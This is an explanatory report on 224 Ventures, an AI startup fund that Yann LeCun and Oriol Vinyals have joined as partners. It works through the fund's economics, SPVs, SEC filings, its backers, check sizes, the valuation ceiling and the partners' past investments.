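# 224 Ventures, the AI Startup Fund Joined by Yann LeCun and Oriol Vinyals

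## What was announced and how a venture fund works

224 Ventures is a venture capital firm in the San Francisco Bay Area that invests in young artificial intelligence companies. A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys shares in startups, and hopes to sell those shares years later for much more. Shaun Johnson, an engineer turned investor, founded 224 and runs it. On Wednesday 5 August 2026, the firm announced that two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Oriol Vinyals, were joining as partners. It also said it had more than $100 million in assets under management, which is the total across all the pools of money it manages.

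The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* gives the fullest account of the launch. It reports that the firm will write checks of $1 million to $5 million to startups worth less than $100 million. A check is the amount a fund invests in one company in one round of fundraising. The firm will not lead rounds, so another investor will negotiate the price and terms, and 224 will invest alongside. It is mainly looking for early-stage AI applications, especially from researchers who can build models without spending much, and will also consider robotics and AI infrastructure. It had made several investments by launch day but did not name them.

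The $100 million includes more than the main early-stage fund, which had raised about $30 million toward a target of $81 million. Most of the rest is in separate pools. The University of Illinois is the anchor investor, a large early backer whose commitment helps a fund attract others. Most of the other backers are individuals who work in AI. Everything Startups' *224 Ventures*, an entry in a subscription directory of funds, puts their number at 244.

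### The three partners

Johnson studied electrical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin and at Stanford, then earned an MBA at Berkeley. AIX Ventures' *Shaun Johnson*, a profile on his previous firm's site, lists jobs as vice president of engineering, product and design at Lilt, a translation software company, and vice president of product and design at NimbleRx, a pharmacy technology company. In 2021 he and the AI researcher Richard Socher started AIX Ventures, which invests in early-stage AI startups and raised a second fund of $202 million in February 2024. Johnson left in December 2025. Neither he nor AIX would comment on the reasons, according to Infinity Compliance's *AIX Ventures cofounder Shaun Johnson departs*, an undated repost of a news story. Partners leave funds for many ordinary reasons, but anyone about to commit money to Johnson for a decade should ask why he left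 and call a former colleague.

LeCun is the most famous of the three. He did much of the early work on convolutional neural networks, which much of modern image recognition uses. Fortune (2025) reports that in the mid-1990s NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built his handwritten-digit reader into its check-reading machines, which at one point processed 10% to 20% of all checks in the United States. He later joined New York University and, according to Global Finance, led AI research at Meta for 12 years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

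LeCun's job at Meta ended in late 2025, after Mark Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of Meta's AI strategy. Smith (2025) reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that LeCun was in talks to fund his own startup within a month of announcing his exit. He is now executive chairman of that startup, AMI Labs. 224 is his second attempt at a venture fund. The first collapsed within eight hours in July 2026.

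Vinyals spent 13 years at Google. He worked there on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a neural network turns one string of symbols into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. He also worked on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. He then co-led AlphaStar, a program that reached the top rank of human play in the strategy game StarCraft II. After that, he and Jeff Dean were technical co-leads of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

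On the day 224 made its announcement, Vinyals left Google DeepMind to co-found Discovery Loop, a startup intended to automate scientific research. The headline of The Next Web's launch story still calls him "Gemini co-lead", which is now his former job. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff about the day's changes. Pichai named Dean and the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat as leaving but did not mention Vinyals.

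Still, the evidence for his exit is strong. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* quotes his farewell note, in which he credits "the same person who brought me in" with talking him into the new venture. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Discovery Loop, lists him as one of the company's four founders, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he is joining Dean there. HedgeCo's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reported in December that the company had since raised $1.2 billion in its first round.

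Vinyals knows from long experience how a large lab builds a frontier model, which could help a founder considering investment from 224. But he no longer has a position inside Google from which to make introductions, and LeCun no longer has one at Meta.

### One dollar through a fund

Limited partners supply a fund's money and can lose no more than they agreed to put in. The general partner runs the fund and picks the investments. Legally, the general partner is usually a company jointly owned by the people called "partners".

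Investors in a venture fund, called limited partners, keep the money they commit until the general partner calls for it. The general partner does this in instalments over the first few years, as it finds companies to back. The fund usually runs for about ten years, and limited partners have no right to withdraw early.

The general partner takes part of the dollar as a management fee, commonly about 2% a year of the money committed, to cover salaries, lawyers and other running costs. Over ten years, that comes to 20 cents, which leaves 80 cents to invest in companies. The 20 cents is a somewhat high estimate, since many funds lower the fee after the first five years or so, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

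The fund might spread that 80 cents over twenty startups, four cents each. Each startup issues new shares to the fund and spends the cash on staff and computing. It owes no interest and has no repayment date. The fund usually gets money back only when someone buys the company or its shares, or when the company lists on a stock exchange. For many startups, none of this ever happens at a good price.

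Suppose ten of the twenty companies fail and nine return exactly what the fund paid, a total of 36 cents. For the fund to triple its 80 cents to $2.40, the last company has to return $2.04, or 51 times the four cents invested in it. These proportions are invented, but venture returns really are lopsided, which is why investors worry more about missing the one great company than about backing several bad ones. This also explains the appeal of partners like LeCun and Vinyals, who might hear of such a company early or recognise it when others do not.

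Out of the $2.40, the limited partner usually first gets back the whole dollar, including the 20 cents spent on fees. The remaining $1.40 is profit, and the general partner typically keeps 20% of it, a share called carried interest. That is 28 cents, which leaves the limited partner with $2.12.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Limited partner commits | $1.00 |
| Management fees over ten years | $0.20 |
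| Invested in startups | $0.80 |
| Proceeds if the investments triple | $2.40 |
| Profit after returning the dollar | $1.40 |
| General partner's 20% share | $0.28 |
| Limited partner receives | $2.12 |

So if the investments triple, the limited partner's money roughly doubles. If they grow by only 25%, the 80 cents becomes a dollar, the limited partner breaks even after a decade, and the general partner earns only its fees.

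The 2% and 20% are conventions, and The Next Web's report on the launch gives neither rate for 224, so a prospective limited partner has to get them from the firm. If the main fund reaches its $81 million target, a 2% fee would bring in about $1.6 million a year, enough for a small team. If its investments triple, carried interest at 20% would come to about $22.7 million on the assumptions above. The Next Web reports that the three partners will split any profits equally. If "profits" means the carried interest, each would receive around $7.6 million, most of it many years from now.

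### What a "Frontier AI Partner" does

The Everything Startups directory lists Johnson as founder and managing partner, and both LeCun and Vinyals as "Frontier AI Partner". "Frontier AI Partner" is not a standard rank in venture capital, so the title alone doesn't explain their duties. According to the directory, all three partners help find and assess every investment, and vote on it.

Finding deals largely depends on hearing about startups before their funding rounds fill up, and former students and colleagues are a good source of such news. A researcher assessing a deal would judge whether a technical claim holds up, such as whether a team's small model can do what its founders expect or whether a larger lab will overtake it within months. The vote then commits the fund's money.

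Running the firm also involves raising money from limited partners, negotiating contracts, calling in the instalments, reporting on results and keeping up with each company after investing in it. The Next Web reports that Johnson will run the firm, and he is the only one of the three without a startup of his own.

Johnson has worked this way before. According to its launch post, AIX Ventures started with a $50 million fund and a full-time team led by Johnson. Its investing partners were AI experts with other work, including the Stanford professor Christopher Manning and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. The reasoning was that "top AI practitioners need to be practicing AI," because an investor who stops doing research soon loses the knowledge that made them useful. This is reasonable, but it leaves the partners less time for the fund. AIX's larger second fund shows that investors were willing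 to back the arrangement again, though not how much the experts contributed to the results.

LeCun and Vinyals are more than advisers at 224. They vote on every deal and get the same share of the profits as Johnson, for what looks like much less of the work. Venture firms often put well-known scientists on an advisory board, where they have no vote and little money at stake. The profit share gives LeCun and Vinyals a reason to care about the outcome, but it does not commit them to any particular amount of time.

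The Next Web reports that the partners vote together, but not whether a vote must be unanimous. Under majority rule, any two of the three partners could approve an investment without the third's support. If votes must be unanimous, a partner too busy to study a deal could hold it up. A founder who wants the check mainly for LeCun's judgment should ask whether he will look at the company himself before the vote and how often he would be available afterwards.

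The title "Frontier AI Partner" has weaker support than the duties. It appears in two directories, Everything Startups and Private Equity List's *224 Ventures*, and in NFX's *Investing Profile* of LeCun. All three listings probably go back to the same announcement, since Everything Startups refers to the firm's launch materials and the two directories describe the firm in very similar terms. The phrase is most likely 224's own, but the listings repeat it second-hand and don't establish what rights come with the title.

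Directories of this kind also contain mistakes. Everything Startups and Private Equity List both describe Vinyals as a former senior research scientist, while Axios calls him a vice president. Everything Startups also still lists a DeepMind email address for him and dates the announcement to 6 August, a day late. NFX lists LeCun as a 224 partner who invests $5,000 to $50,000 at a time. That range presumably reflects his personal investing, since 224's smallest check is $1 million.

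The Next Web is a better guide overall because it separates the money raised from the money the firm hopes to raise and attributes the forecast of total assets to Johnson. But a launch story depends heavily on what the firm chooses to disclose, and its figures are not audited. Someone about to invest would need to read the limited partnership agreement, the contract between the fund and its backers, which should set out the fees and the division of profits. An investor would also want to know who controls the general partner, how the three votes count, and what happens to the fund if LeCun or Vinyals leaves.

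## Where the $100 million comes from

Only about $30 million of the $100 million belonged to the early-stage fund at launch. The Next Web reports that 224 had also put more than $60 million into growth-stage AI companies, which are established businesses raising money to expand. It invested that money through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate pools that each buy into a single company.

The split matters to founders because 224 can invest the SPV money only in the companies the SPVs were raised for. A first-round investment from 224 would come from its $30 million fund, which the firm hopes to grow to $81 million. Everything Startups lists $100 million as the firm's total and the fund's size as undisclosed.

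The reported amounts add up to slightly less than the reported totals. The $30 million and $60 million sum to $90 million, about $10 million short of the headline $100 million. Johnson also forecast that assets would reach at least $150 million once the early-stage fund closes to new investors, but $81 million plus $60 million is only $141 million.

| | At launch | If the fund reaches its target |
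|---|---|---|
| Early-stage fund | about $30 million | $81 million |
| SPVs, as reported | more than $60 million | more than $60 million |
| Sum of these parts | more than $90 million | more than $141 million |
| Firm's stated total | more than $100 million | at least $150 million |
| Implied amount outside the fund | about $70 million | about $69 million |

The two gaps are almost the same size, so the most likely explanation is that "more than $60 million" means roughly $70 million. Johnson might also be counting a rise in the value of the SPVs' shares, or new SPVs he expects to raise. The forecast is plausible under any of these explanations, but it depends on raising another $51 million for the main fund, which is 63% of the target. New funds often miss their targets. At a 2% fee, a fund that stayed at $30 million would bring in $600,000 a year, enough to pay only a small team.

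Assets under management is also a loose measure. Investment advisers that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, count the current value of their private funds' holdings plus any money that limited partners have promised but not yet paid. A firm can count differently in a press announcement. The $30 million "raised" is probably the total that limited partners have promised, of which the fund has probably received only part.

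The total can also grow without new money. If the SPVs bought $60 million of shares and the companies then raised money at prices 17% higher, 224 could value those shares at about $70 million. The $10 million gain would be on paper until the SPVs sold the shares.

If Johnson raised all the SPV money after leaving AIX in December 2025, he placed more than $60 million in about eight months, before LeCun and Vinyals publicly joined. That's a good start for a new firm. It shows that investors will follow Johnson into companies that are already doing well, though finding unknown companies takes a different skill.

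### How an SPV differs from a fund

A limited partner in a fund commits money before knowing which companies the fund will invest in. An SPV investor usually knows the company and the price before deciding whether to invest. Alumni Ventures' *Seed-Stage Startup Investing*, a sales page from a firm that offers both, advises, "Invest in funds for maximum coverage. Invest deal-by-deal for maximum exposure." The word "exposure" understates the risk, since an SPV holds only one company and has no other investment to offset a loss.

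The difference also affects fees. Some SPV managers charge a yearly fee, others charge once at the start, and most take a share of the profit. In a fund, losses usually reduce the profit that the general partner shares in, while an SPV manager calculates the profit on each SPV separately.

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into each of two companies, and one fails while the other triples. Ignoring management fees, if the investor used a separate SPV for each company, the manager takes 20% of the $200,000 profit on the winner, or $40,000, leaving the investor with $260,000. If a fund made the same two investments, the manager would take 20% of the overall profit of $100,000, or $20,000, leaving the investor with $280,000. Over many deals, an investor in SPVs can therefore pay noticeably more for the same results, even at the same rate.

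A growth-stage company is less likely to fail outright than a new startup, which offsets some of the risk of owning only one. But its price already reflects that lower risk, leaving much less room for the fiftyfold gain an early-stage fund needs from its best company.

SPVs can also carry several layers of fees, because some own a stake in another SPV instead of the company's shares, and each layer can charge its own fee. Some have little professional oversight. For example, Preamble X Capital, which has no connection to 224, discloses in its offering papers that its fund operates without a registered investment adviser. Sydecar, which administers SPVs, warns in its *Risk Disclosures* that even after a successful sale, an SPV may have to compensate the buyer if it made inaccurate statements about the company it sold. The administrator can hold back investors' payouts to cover this, or recall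 money it has already paid them.

The Next Web's report does not name the growth-stage companies or give the terms of 224's SPVs. An investor offered a place in one would need to know whether it owns the shares directly and what fees apply at each layer.

### The SEC filings

Private funds generally sell their interests under an exemption from SEC registration and file a short notice called Form D, normally within 15 days of the first sale. For example, Newest Business' *Starship Ventures SPV XXIV* summarizes an unrelated SPV's Form D, which lists an $800,000 offering that had sold out to three investors, with a $100,000 minimum and a first sale on 18 March 2026.

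Public reporting on 224's filings is much less detailed. Pipeline Road (2026), a website that publishes short news stories about SEC filings, relies on the index pages of EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Those pages omit the amount offered, the amount sold and the number of investors. Pipeline Road reports that 224 Ventures SPV Series LP, Series B1 filed a Form D on 8 July 2026, four weeks before the firm's public launch. A second Pipeline Road story gives the same accession number (the SEC's serial number for a filing), so both stories describe the same filing and SPV.

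The name "Series B1" suggests that 224 has set up one partnership divided into several series, each with its own investors and holding. Delaware law allows this, and it saves the cost of creating a new partnership for every deal. If so, the July filing covers only part of the $60 million, and other filings may cover the rest.

The main fund's Form D would be more useful, because it would show how much of the $81 million the fund had sold by a given date. EDGAR is the place to look for it. The figures may be out of date, since a fund doesn't have to amend the form each time another investor joins. It must file an amendment if it is still selling a year later, which for Series B1 would be July 2027. The SEC also may not have reviewed the information, according to a standard warning in the header of Okeanos Venture Partners I's *Form D*, another unrelated filing. Still, the form is better evidence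 than a press announcement, because a manager who lies on it is taking a legal risk.

Form ADV, which advisers file about themselves, would help even more. Many venture firms are "exempt reporting advisers", which skip full registration but still complete part of the form, listing each private fund's gross assets and number of owners. For example, the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order No. E-2020-0012* cites a March 2021 Form ADV in which Alumni Ventures reported $425 million in private fund assets. That firm also ran separate funds under a series umbrella. A similar filing from 224 would let a reader check the $100 million fund by fund.

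Under these rules, an adviser that runs only venture capital funds can stay exempt at any size. An adviser with other kinds of private funds has generally had to register once it manages $150 million in the United States, the same figure as Johnson's forecast. An SPV usually doesn't qualify as a venture capital fund if it buys shares from employees or earlier investors instead of from the company. So the way 224's SPVs got their shares could determine how closely the SEC supervises the firm.

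### Who is allowed to invest

The July filing shows which exemption 224 claimed for Series B1. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a business that mainly owns securities must register and follow the rules for mutual funds, including strict limits on borrowing. Private funds avoid this through one of two exemptions.

Section 3(c)(1) covers funds with up to 100 investors, or up to 250 for a venture capital fund that raises no more than $12 million. Section 3(c)(7) covers funds whose investors are all "qualified purchasers", which generally means owning at least $5 million in investments for an individual and $25 million for most institutions. The 1940 act doesn't limit the number of investors in these funds, but a separate law usually requires public reporting once a fund has 2,000. These figures are from the end of 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to raise the 250-investor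 and $12 million limits, so those two may have changed.

224 claimed the Section 3(c)(7) exclusion for Series B1, so everyone in that SPV should be a qualified purchaser, except some of the firm's own staff, who are exempt from that requirement.

The main fund's exemption is less clear. Everything Startups counts 244 limited partners, well over the usual limit of 100, and an $81 million fund is far too big for the 250-investor rule. If all 244 are in the main fund, it can't rely on Section 3(c)(1) alone. It might admit only qualified purchasers, or 224 might run two partnerships that invest in the same companies, one for up to 100 less wealthy investors and one for qualified purchasers. With two partnerships, at least 144 of the 244 would need $5 million in investments. Alternatively, the 244 may include people who invested only in SPVs, in which case the main fund has fewer than 244 backers.

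### The limited partners

The AI workers who make up most of the limited partners include startup founders, leaders at Fortune 500 companies and researchers at the labs that build the most advanced models, according to The Next Web. The group also includes chief AI officers, engineering leaders and sales executives, and its members are in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Paris, Toronto, London and Tel Aviv, according to Everything Startups.

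The figure of 244 has weak support because its only source is an Everything Startups entry that contains other errors. It also differs from the firm's name by one digit, so it could be a typo. The number of owners on Form ADV would be better evidence, though adding up the owners of several vehicles would count some people twice.

Even if the number is right and most limited partners work in AI, most of the money may come from elsewhere. Neither The Next Web nor the directory gives the size of the University of Illinois's commitment, but suppose it was $20 million of the $30 million raised, and 243 individuals committed the rest, an average of about $41,000 each. The university would then be one of 244 limited partners and would supply two-thirds of the money.

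How the commitments are distributed affects how much say each investor has in the fund. Limited partners usually vote on matters such as extending the fund's life or removing the general partner, and fund agreements normally count those votes by money committed, so one large institution can outvote a couple of hundred engineers. It may also get a seat on the fund's advisory committee, which typically reviews conflicts of interest. A prospective limited partner therefore has good reason to ask what share of the commitments the largest investor holds.

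### Which University of Illinois

"The University of Illinois" could refer to either of two bodies. The University of Illinois System runs three universities, and its investment office manages its assets under policies set by the trustees. The University of Illinois Foundation, a related organisation, raises and invests donations. According to a University of Illinois report to the trustees, the two pools of money are separate and the Foundation has its own independent board.

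The System's long-term pool held $1.16 billion at the end of March 2026, according to the *First Quarter 2026 Investment Update* (2026) that Fund Evaluation Group, the System's investment consultant, prepared for the trustees. About 12% of that, or $139 million, was in private equity, where a venture fund would normally belong. The update names no individual funds. The Foundation's endowment is larger, at $3.06 billion, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *UI Foundation failed to meet endowment return benchmark with 3.3%* (2026).

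A $10 million commitment would be about 0.3% of the Foundation's endowment but 7% of the System's private equity holdings. On size alone, the Foundation looks like the more natural anchor investor.

The System and the Foundation have both backed venture capital before. Illinois Ventures, a venture firm tied to the university, names them among the backers of its fund for university-linked startups. So it's still unclear who 224's anchor is, and both may have invested.

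Neither the Foundation nor the System has an investment record that would justify other investors skipping their own checks, though an anchor investor can reassure them because a large institution will normally have read the contracts and called references. CU-CitizenAccess reports that the Foundation's endowment returned 3.3% in fiscal year 2025, against a benchmark of 13.2%. The System's private equity holdings returned 1.4% in the year to March 2026, against 10.9% for their benchmark, according to Fund Evaluation Group. Over ten years they returned 11.7% a year, against 13.5% for the benchmark.

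The quickest way to identify the anchor investor is to ask Johnson which body signed and for how much. If the System signed, its annual investment report to the trustees should list the commitment among that year's new ones. Because the System is a public body, anyone can also request the record under Illinois's freedom of information law, though the law lets it withhold some information that private funds share in confidence.

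## What a $1 million to $5 million check buys

224 invests $1 million to $5 million in companies worth less than $100 million, at a price another investor has negotiated. It invests at pre-seed and seed, a startup's first two rounds of outside funding. The directory Everything Startups lists its interests as AI applications, robotics, infrastructure, researchers who can build models cheaply, and "core intelligence", which presumably means the models themselves. The directory gives its regions as North America and the Middle East. That is odd, because LeCun's own startup and some of the limited partners are in Paris, so a European founder may want to ask before ruling 224 out.

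A check of $1 million to $5 million suits companies that can build on a model someone else has trained. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) says that such models and AI coding tools have lowered the cost of starting a technology company. A few million dollars might also be enough for a researcher to train a small model, perhaps by distilling a larger one. Robotics companies are harder to start with this amount because they must pay for hardware before they have anything to sell. However, Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that hardware founders increasingly borrow to build a first version before they sell shares.

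The average seed-stage startup has 6.2 employees, according to *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*, Sierra Ventures' summary of a talk by Peter Walker of Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups. If each employee costs $250,000 a year (an illustrative figure, and probably low for AI researchers in San Francisco), $2.5 million pays the team for about 19 months, with nothing left for computing. The median wait between seed and Series A, the next round, is about 23 months, so most founders will need the rest of the seed round as well as 224's check.

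### How many companies the fund can back

If the main fund reaches its $81 million target, it could write first checks of $2.5 million each to 17 companies. This assumes that fees take 20% of the fund, leaving $64.8 million, and that 224 reserves a third of that to invest again in companies that do well, leaving about $43 million for first checks. Under the same assumptions, the $30 million raised by launch would cover six companies.

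These assumptions are illustrative, since 224 has not published its fees or reserve policy. The assumed fee is 2% a year for ten years. In Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025*, 2% is the median fee for the period when a fund is making new investments. Reserves vary more. AV, a firm that spreads its money across many lead investors, holds back about 20%. At that rate, 224 could back 20 companies instead of 17.

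### Investing without leading

If a startup raises $10 million at a post-money valuation of $50 million, which is the agreed value of the company including the new money, the investors together get 20% of it. The lead investor negotiates that price, checks the company's accounts and contracts, and usually puts in the most money. A typical lead in a seed round now supplies about 60% of the money, up from 50%, according to *Can Small VC Funds Lead Competitive Seed Rounds Today* (Walker, 2026). At that share, the lead in this example would invest $6 million for 12% of the company. If 224 invested $2.5 million, it would get 5%, and smaller investors would share the remaining 3%.

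By not leading rounds, 224 can back more companies. At $6 million each, its $43 million would cover only seven. It also avoids most of the negotiation and the years of board meetings that often come with leading. It can join rounds it would have lost if it had competed to lead them, because a founder who has already chosen a lead can still add LeCun and Vinyals.

The firm could afford to lead smaller rounds, though. A 60% share of the median AI seed round is about $2.6 million, well within 224's check size. Pebblebed, another fund for technical founders, writes $2 million to $5 million checks and does lead. Walker argues that a fund of $30 million to $75 million can own large stakes if it stays out of the biggest seed rounds. 224's choice not to lead probably has more to do with its partners' time than with money, since two of the three have startups of their own.

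The main drawback is that 224 doesn't control the price. If the lead investor overpays, 224 has to overpay too or decline to invest. A non-lead investor also rarely gets a board seat, so it has little formal say if the company changes direction or needs a new chief executive.

224 can also lose its place in the round. When investors offer more than the company wants to raise, the founder usually protects the lead investor's share and cuts everyone else's. Roughly one in ten seed rounds last year had a single investor, according to Sierra Ventures' summary. A famous partner gives the founder a reason to keep 224 in, though perhaps for $1 million instead of the $2.5 million it wanted.

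Having to write a smaller check than planned can be a good sign about the company. In *The Truth About Check Sizing*, Othman (2025) analysed more than 15,000 seed investments on the platform AngelList and found that fund managers' smaller-than-usual checks did better than their normal ones. He thinks this is probably because the most sought-after startups had little room for each investor. If so, 224 will tend to get its smallest stakes in the companies it most wants, and it should be wary when a founder readily accepts the full $5 million.

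After 224 agrees to invest, the founder still has to settle the price and complete the round. According to Everything Startups, the firm helps founders assemble the other investors, which is useful only if one of them will lead. The exception is pre-seed, when many founders raise money on a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a short contract that turns into shares at a later round. Each investor can sign one separately, so 224 could invest before the founder has a lead.

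### What AI startups cost in 2026

PitchBook, which tracks private investment, and Carta publish the most useful current prices. The PitchBook figures below are medians for AI startups in the first quarter, from *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The Carta figures are medians for software companies of all kinds in the six months to July, from *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026).

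| Round | PitchBook: value before new money | PitchBook: amount raised | PitchBook: share sold | Carta: valuation | Carta: amount raised | Carta: share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $18.7 million | $4.3 million | 22.6% | $24.3 million | $4.1 million | 18% |
| Series A | $78 million | $23 million | 21.3% | $80 million | $14.4 million | 18% |
| Series B | $270.8 million | $45 million | 15.9% | $191 million | $25 million | 12% |

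Carta's valuations appear to include the money raised in the round, since $14.4 million is exactly 18% of $80 million. Adding that money to PitchBook's seed figure gives about $23 million, which roughly matches Carta's. AI startups are valued only slightly higher than others at seed, $18.7 million against $18 million, but 84% higher by Series A.

A $2.5 million check doesn't fit easily into a typical seed round. If the lead takes 60% of a median $4.3 million round, the other investors share $1.7 million. With the same split, the round would have to be at least $6.25 million to leave $2.5 million for 224, and at least $12.5 million to leave $5 million. About 60% of seed rounds in 2025 raised less than $5 million, according to Walker's March figures.

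So 224 will have to write checks near the bottom of its range, take most of the round that the lead investor leaves, or favour larger and more expensive rounds. The invented startup's round is of this last kind, at more than twice the usual price of an AI seed company. Pre-seed companies are cheaper, with a median value of $13 million before the new money, so a $1 million check could buy up to about 7% of one.

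Founders also have to show more than they used to. In *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026), the investor Roseanne Wincek says that $1 million of annual recurring revenue once got a startup a Series A, and that a startup probably now needs that much to raise "a decent seed". Teams with famous employers on their résumés are an exception and can raise very large rounds with only a slide deck.

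### What the $100 million ceiling rules out

The $100 million ceiling excludes very few seed deals. According to Sierra Ventures' summary of Carta data, the median seed valuation is $20 million and only 5% of rounds exceed $80 million, so fewer than 5% exceed $100 million. A reasonable estimate is 3%, if valuations follow a log-normal distribution, which often fits this kind of data.

In the Bay Area, where 224 is based, the median is $26 million and the 95th percentile is $162 million. The same method gives an estimate of about 11% of seed rounds there above the ceiling, compared with about 1% in the rest of the country. These estimates are rough because each uses only two points of the distribution.

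The ceiling matters much more at Series A, where the median AI company was worth about $101 million after its round in the first quarter. The ceiling therefore excludes roughly half of such companies, or fewer if 224 counts the value before the new money, which The Next Web's report leaves unclear. Across all sectors, the median Series A company was worth about $83 million after its round in the first half of the year, according to Stanford, Zheng and Gao. Crunchbase counts about 1,200 US Series A rounds a year, so the ceiling probably excludes fewer than 600 of them.

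Valuations are also rising towards 224's limit. In 2025 the median AI Series A company was worth about $76 million after its round, which is comfortably under the limit. If 224 invests the fund over several years without raising the limit, it will increasingly be restricted to seed rounds.

The valuation ceiling excludes the companies that receive most US venture money. Stanford and colleagues report that rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of that money in the first half of 2026. Any company that raises $100 million is worth more than that afterwards, which puts it above the ceiling. Vinyals's own startup, Discovery Loop, is far above it after a $1.2 billion seed round.

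That is a drawback for 224 in particular, because the founders LeCun and Vinyals are best placed to know, senior researchers leaving large labs, are also the ones who can most easily raise money at prices 224 won't pay. Carta puts the median Series A valuation for companies building foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) at about $300 million. 224's interest in researchers who need little capital is a sensible response, provided those researchers don't accept a larger offer anyway.

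### What one company has to sell for

The 5% that 224 buys in the invented startup will shrink. Each time the company issues new shares, existing owners hold a smaller percentage, which investors call dilution. Suppose it halves the stake to 2.5% by the time someone buys the company. Then the price at which that one stake returns the whole fund is:

sale price = fund size ÷ (check ÷ post-money valuation × fraction left after dilution)

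With these numbers, limited partners would break even if one company sold for $81 million ÷ (2.5 ÷ 50 × 0.5), or about $3.2 billion, and every other investment failed. A fund that stayed at $30 million would need a sale at $1.2 billion, but would have only six companies that might reach that price.

It is realistic to assume that an early investor's percentage stake will halve. According to PitchBook, the median AI startup sells a 21.3% stake at Series A, 15.9% at Series B, 12.2% at Series C and 6% in a later round. An early investor in a company that sold these stakes would keep 0.787 × 0.841 × 0.878 × 0.94, or about 55%, of their original percentage. New shares for employees would bring that closer to half.

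The result depends heavily on the valuation and the check size. Each cell below gives the stake 224 would buy, then the sale price at which that stake, once halved, would return $81 million.

| Check | Companies the fund can back | At $25 million post-money | At $50 million | At $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 43 | 4%; $4.1 billion | 2%; $8.1 billion | 1%; $16.2 billion |
| $2.5 million | 17 | 10%; $1.6 billion | 5%; $3.2 billion | 2.5%; $6.5 billion |
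| $5 million | 8 | 20%; $0.8 billion | 10%; $1.6 billion | 5%; $3.2 billion |

A non-lead investor usually can't get the best of these stakes. If a startup sells 20% of itself and the lead takes 60% of the round, the other investors share 8% of the company. Even if 224 took all of that, it would need the startup to sell for about $2 billion. Not leading lets the fund spread the same money across more companies, but the clearest drawback is that each one has to become bigger before it matters to the fund.

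224 could use its reserve to keep a 5% stake by buying 5% of each later round. At PitchBook's median AI round sizes, that would cost $1.15 million at Series A, $2.25 million at Series B and $4.1 million at Series C. The total is $7.5 million, three times the first check. The $21.6 million reserve would cover all three rounds for two companies, with some left over for the Series A rounds of others.

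If 224 kept its stake at 5%, a $1.6 billion sale would return the fund. But its later investments would earn a lower return because 224 would buy those shares at higher prices. The half of the stake bought with the first check and the half bought later would each bring in about $40 million, which is 16 times the first check but only about five times the $7.5 million invested later. 224 also needs a contractual right to join later rounds, called a pro rata right. Companies often grant this right only to investors above a certain size, so a small check may not come with one.

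### Why a few winners decide the result

Most of the 17 companies will not come close to $3.2 billion. Walker's talk suggests that 28% to 35% of seed companies will eventually reach Series A, which would be five or six of the 17. Among those, results will likely be very unequal. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, found that early-stage returns follow a power law, in which a few very large outcomes supply most of the total profit.

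The same pattern holds for the whole market. The sales of xAI and Wiz made up 81.2% of the money from US venture exits in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), while the median North American fund started since 2019 has returned less than 10% a year.

The odds for seed companies depend partly on price. According to Sierra Ventures, 5.6% of the most expensive quarter of companies funded between 2016 and 2020 became unicorns (companies worth at least $1 billion), against 0.8% of the cheapest quarter. But the chance of a 25-fold return was slightly higher at the cheapest prices, 10.6% against 8.8%. This supports a price ceiling, since a fund can make excellent returns on cheap companies that never become famous. *The Myth of the VC Power Law* (Nada, 2026) similarly argues that a fund needs to own enough of outcomes that are large relative to its size, but doesn't have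 to be in the biggest ones. That gives an $81 million fund an advantage over a $1 billion fund, which would need a $40 billion sale from the same stake.

However, 224's example pays off at a valuation that is awkward in the current market. Walker said in the talk that stock market listings are effectively closed to companies worth less than $5 billion to $8 billion, and that acquisitions between $1 billion and $3 billion are scarce. A company worth $3.2 billion falls between those ranges, so 224 might have to wait or sell its shares privately to another investor, often at a discount.

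The number of companies matters as much as their quality. At the 5.6% rate, a fund with 17 companies has about a 62% chance of at least one unicorn, and a fund with six has about 29%. These figures treat each company's fate as independent, which overstates the chances for a fund that invests only in AI, because one fall in prices could hurt all its companies. A partner who picked unicorns at twice the usual rate would raise the chance to about 51% with six companies and 87% with 17.

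## What the partners' past investments show

Johnson's former firm, LeCun and Vinyals all invested in the seed round of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. It was one of the best AI seed deals of 2022. But there is too little public information to tell whether 224's partners pick unicorns at twice the usual rate.

Perplexity raised $3.1 million in its seed round, which PipeSeed's directory page *Yann LeCun* dates to September 2022. Employbl's *Perplexity AI* lists nine seed investors, including LeCun, Vinyals and Pieter Abbeel of AIX. Fortune (2023) reported that LeCun invested in the next round, a $26 million Series A. But Perplexity's press release on that round, which CMSWire republished, lists LeCun and Vinyals as prior investors, and the company is the better authority on its own shareholders.

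LeCun has the longest record of the three. The Next Web names him as an investor in Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. PipeSeed lists ten deals he made in nine companies, including Wayve, a London company working on self-driving cars. In 2026 he backed Sooth Labs, which builds models to forecast political and market events, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists him among more than 200 individual investors in Discovery Loop, Vinyals's startup. The launch coverage names only one past investment by Vinyals, in Perplexity.

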